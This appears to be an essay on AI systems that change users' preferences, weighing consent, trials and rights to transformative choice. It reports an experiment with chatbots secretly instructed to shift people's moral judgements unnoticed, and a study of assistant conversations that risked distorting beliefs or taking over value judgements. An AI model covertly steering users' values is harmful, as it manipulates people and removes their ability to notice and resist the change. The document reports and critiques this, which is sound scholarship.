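In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose a longer list of requirements. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values. In their proposal, a system should serve the person's well-being as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that meet five conditions.

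We can test them by imagining a gentler version of the sect that tells no lies and lets members leave with their savings. The woman goes there for a free meal, without understanding how much the sect will change her, and soon becomes a contented member.

| Condition | What the system must do | Result for the gentler sect |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Avoid putting the layers of her preferences into lasting conflict | Passes |
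| Reflective endorsement | Leave her satisfied with what happened, judged by her preferences at the end | Passes |
| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences close enough to those she would have had under a baseline | Depends on the limit |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid increasing factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences | Passes |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants | Passes |

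It may be right that the gentler sect does so well, since many people live contentedly in religious communities that they joined without knowing what to expect. The comparison with the workshop is more worrying. If the woman comes to enjoy earning a wage but still believes that a good wife stays at home, her wants conflict with her values. The convert, whose wants and values agree, does better on coherence, even though the woman's conflict may be a sign that she is thinking for herself.

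Reflective endorsement depends on a person's final preferences. Kanwal and Tran measure dissatisfaction by the preferences held at the end of the period, so Pettigrew's contented parent passes easily. They mention that a designer could instead require endorsement over a stretch of time, which would at least exclude approval that lasted only a few days.

Their condition on bounded influence has two parts:

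Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time *t*.

Here Δ(t) is the distance at time *t* between the preferences the person is expected to have with the system and those expected under the baseline. B is a budget for the whole period, and δ is a limit at each moment. If the distance is the change in the woman's rating of the workshop, from 6 to 12, and she stays changed, then 6 is counted every month and a budget of 60 runs out after ten months. Over a long enough period, any fixed budget would rule out every lasting change that the baseline would not have produced, including changes people are glad of. The limit δ is meant to restrict the speed of change, but as written it restricts how far she can be from the baseline at any moment, so a sudden change and a gradual one of the same size can both meet it.

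Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction. Preserving that person's agency might require the system to intervene. They also say that somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements. The list is useful because it requires a designer to state those judgements openly, but it doesn't supply them.

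### Persuasion that went unnoticed

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is a harder test than the sect. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, including a manager's promotion of a relative who performed poorly. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above the midpoint of 5, and for strictness if it was below.

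Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 by the follow-up. For the 26 people who also had ratings below the midpoint, those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. The average rating for the cases discussed with the neutral chatbot barely changed. People found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

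The design calls for some caution because the persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people are asked again, even if nobody tries to persuade them. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The neutral chatbot's steady average would not have been enough to rule it out, because high and low ratings can drift in opposite directions and cancel out. They also inferred that people were unaware of the persuasion because the two chatbots received similar scores, but asking people would have provided stronger evidence.

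If the effect is real, it could satisfy most of the five conditions. Half a point is a small shift, and it need not involve any false belief about the facts. Epistemic integrity doesn't cover moral disagreement. The experiment did not ask whether people endorsed their new judgements, but someone who still holds a view after two weeks would probably say she agrees with it. Ammann's account does identify what went wrong. People can't slow or redirect a process if they don't know it is happening, so a system that hides its aim removes the control that made Daniel's case acceptable.

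### A right to find out

In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) asks when we may try to stop someone else from making a transformative choice. In one example, Adam is thinking of becoming a parent, and his brother Charlie considers trying to prevent it. Charlie can't settle whether he may do so by asking if parenthood would be bad for Adam, because he can't know what it would be like for Adam, even if he has a child himself. If he did know, he would still have to decide whether to count the interests of the present Adam or the future one.

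Akhlaghi avoids both difficulties by giving the present Adam a right to decide whether to discover who he will become, and others a duty not to interfere. He bases this right on the value of self-authorship. Adam can't control who he becomes, because he can't foresee it, but he can control whether he finds out. This gives the earlier self authority without protecting his current tastes, because he is entitled to risk changing them.

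A change that someone welcomes but did not understand beforehand is therefore the central case for this right. The right is not absolute, and Akhlaghi thinks we may stop a person who wants to discover how going on a killing spree would change him. It is also stronger for choices that are likely to alter someone's core values, such as going to university, than for trying a cheeseburger for the first time.

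Akhlaghi thinks even rational persuasion can violate it, if the persuader argues as though he knew what the experience would be like for the other person. A job-matching system could respect this by wording its forecasts carefully. It could say "Most women who took this job came to prefer it", which only reports what happened to other people, rather than "You will love it", which implies knowledge the system doesn't have.

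Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, doubt that we need a new right. They argue that it can't apply to many transformative choices but would apply to many that are unlikely to transform anybody. The killing spree example gives some support to the first objection, because it is odd to say that the would-be killer has a right that happens to be outweighed. They also argue that Akhlaghi's account handles our ignorance no better than the views he rejects. But they agree with him that interfering in such choices, even by argument, is justified less often than people assume.

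Akhlaghi writes about preventing a choice, but a system may also push someone into one. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) defends a matching right not to undergo a transformative experience. He imagines Samuel, a strong seventeen-year-old student who could enter university a year early. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to go instead of letting him finish school, even if going early would make him happier, because he is entitled to affirm the person he has made himself through his own choices. The man in Happy Parent would have the same complaint against the government, even if he was later grateful.

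Silver's argument is weaker for the woman if her family, rather than her own choices, led her to prefer piecework, because she would then have less self-authorship to affirm. Silver accepts a similar result for people who have only recently become autonomous. That wouldn't entitle a system to place her in a job against her will. She can refuse a job because it is her life, whatever the history of her tastes.

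Neither right directly covers a system that never mentions the workshop. Akhlaghi discusses interference by force, manipulation and argument. Leaving out a vacancy is none of these, but it prevents the choice just as effectively. If self-authorship matters, a designer has equally good reasons to make the offer and to accept a refusal.

### Agreeing to a trial

A designer can't wait for philosophers to settle which changes are legitimate, but meanwhile she can ask people to agree to a trial instead of an outcome. The woman can't give well-informed consent to becoming someone who loves the workshop, but she can understand an offer to work there for a month at a stated wage and then decide whether to stay.

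Deep brain stimulation is a close parallel from medicine. A device sends current through electrodes in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and other conditions, and it can change a patient's mood and character as well as their movements. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, argues that being able to switch the device off makes consent easier, because patients can learn what the changed state is like without committing to it.

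Pugh describes a patient whose stimulator relieved his movement problems but made him so manic that he could no longer make decisions about his treatment. With it off, he was mentally competent but so disabled that he would have to live in a nursing home. With it on, he would have to live on a psychiatric ward. After experiencing both states, he chose to have the device on, and he made that choice while it was off.

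Pugh distinguishes a temporary change from one the person can reverse when she wants. A cold is temporary, but nobody can decide when it ends. If the workshop lays the woman off after a month, her placement was temporary, but she did not control when it ended. A proper trial lets her go home when she chooses and keeps her piecework available in the meantime. Somebody has to fund this, perhaps by paying her piecework supplier to hold her place.

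### What a way back is worth

Suppose starting at the workshop costs the woman 0.5 in effort and disruption. There is an even chance that she will come to value the job at 12, and an even chance that she will find it worth only 3. In the second case she would go home if she could, and would still value piecework at 10. Judged by the tastes she would have at the end, the trial scores

(½ × 12) + (½ × 10) − 0.5 = 10.5.

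Judged by her tastes today, the workshop is worth 6 even if she comes to love it, so the same trial scores

(½ × 6) + (½ × 10) − 0.5 = 7.5.

A one-way placement has the same starting cost, but she has to stay whatever she thinks of the job:

| | By her tastes at the end | By her tastes today |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 10 | 10 |
| Trial with a way back | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| One-way placement | 7 | 5.5 |

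The one-way placement is a loss by both her present and her later tastes, so at these odds the system should not make one, whichever self it serves. Adding a way back makes the offer worthwhile by her later tastes, but by her present tastes it only reduces the loss from 4.5 to 2.5. An objective that required every self to agree would therefore still reject the trial.

Being able to return adds less value by her present tastes when she is more likely to love the workshop. If the chance that she will love it is 90%, the trial scores 5.9 by her present tastes and the one-way placement scores 5.5. The difference is small because she will probably stay, which is a loss by her present tastes. The first column again assumes a common scale.

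The conclusion changes if exposure only reveals fixed tastes. Her 6 is then an estimate of a value that is really either 12 or 3, and her existing tastes already determine which. The second column no longer represents what she cares about, and both selves have reason to accept the trial. It gives her an even chance of gaining 2, which is worth 1 on average, and she gives up 0.5 to take it.

She may not know whether a new liking for the workshop would be a discovery or a new taste. Let *q* be the chance that it would be a discovery. The trial then scores 7.5 + 3*q* by her present tastes, which is more than 10 only if *q* is above five-sixths. It is hard to be that confident, since the two are difficult to tell apart even afterwards.

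But the table includes only her ratings of the jobs. The woman may also be curious about what she has been missing, as Daniel was about jazz. If finding out is worth more than 2.5 to her, her present preferences favour the trial even if the workshop would change her. The system can't infer this from her ratings of the two jobs, which is one more reason to ask her.

### Asking again, and keeping both answers

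The system should not treat the question as settled if the woman is enthusiastic after her first week. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that a conversation might distort users' beliefs, take over their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

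Some users sent personal messages that the assistant had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues can't say how common such regret was, because they can't see most of what people do after a conversation. Users may also simply like to hand over decisions. Still, a system that asked users for their opinion only at the end of the conversation would have recorded approval from people who later regretted the result.

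So the service should ask the woman again when the novelty has worn off, perhaps after three months. This can detect enthusiasm that fades, but the experiment with the moral chatbot shows that it can't reveal whether a lasting change came about in an acceptable way.

The service should also keep her earlier ranking alongside the new one, with her reasons for each. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose something similar for patients with brain stimulators. In a fictional example, Ruth has bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low and she refuses a difficult operation that might prolong her life. With it off, she feels able to face the operation. She is legally competent in both states. They suggest asking such patients for their reasons in each state and writing them down word for word.

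If the answers differ, doctors could follow the one given in the patient's usual state, the latest one or the earliest one. They could also show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask her to reconsider, or look for a different treatment that she would choose in both states. Meier and D'Sa don't say that any of these is always best. The usual state may not remain usual, and the latest answer may come from a state she has spent little time in. Showing Ruth her other reasons should help her understand the choice, but she will always read them with the stimulator either on or off, so she can't judge them from a neutral state.

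A different offer for the woman might be mornings at the workshop, if she would accept them both before and after trying the job. If no such offer exists, her old reasons are still useful. If she wrote that she wanted to be at home when her children came back from school, the service can ask whether she still cares about that. The question may remind her of something she has neglected, or she may answer that the children have grown up and the reason no longer applies. But the old ranking should not overrule her. Meier and D'Sa point out that in England and Wales, a competent patient's earlier decision can't bind her when she later makes a different one.

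### Going home as someone else

A right to return protects the woman if she dislikes the workshop. It does much less to protect the tastes she had before she went, because she decides whether to return at the end of the trial, when her tastes may have changed. If she has come to love the job, she won't use the right. Similarly, if the sect's farm offered a free month with a guaranteed ride home, most visitors might never ask for the ride.

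Even if she returns, she may not be the same person who left. Meier and D'Sa make this point about switching off a stimulator. The patient remembers what happened while it was on, and those memories can influence her next decision. The calculation above assumed that piecework would still be worth 10 to the woman after a disappointing month. But she may dislike the workshop and still discover how lonely she is at home. If piecework falls to 8 for her, the trial scores 9.5 by her later tastes, and she would have done better not to go. The trial is better than staying home only if piecework keeps a value above 9.

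Longer trials make this more likely. Pugh cites research on patients with movement disorders in which some benefits continued without stimulation after more than four and a half years of treatment. An earlier study had not found this after six months. A job trial poses a similar problem. It has to last long enough for the novelty to fade, but a longer trial also has more time to change her. Her piecework skills may also decline, and her family may reorganise the household around her wage. After a year she would still have the formal right to go home, but doing so could be far harder than in the first month.

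Somebody also has to decide which trials to offer, since she can't spend a month in each of a thousand jobs. Ranking jobs by her current ratings would mostly select ones like the job she has, and ranking them by how long people stay might select the ones that are hardest to leave. A designer could instead reserve a few trials for work unlike anything she has done, and let her say which kinds of unfamiliar work she is curious about. These trials could help her learn her tastes, much as correlation-breaking bundles do. If she declines them all, the service can keep sending her piecework and ask again in a few months, in case her circumstances or curiosity have changed.
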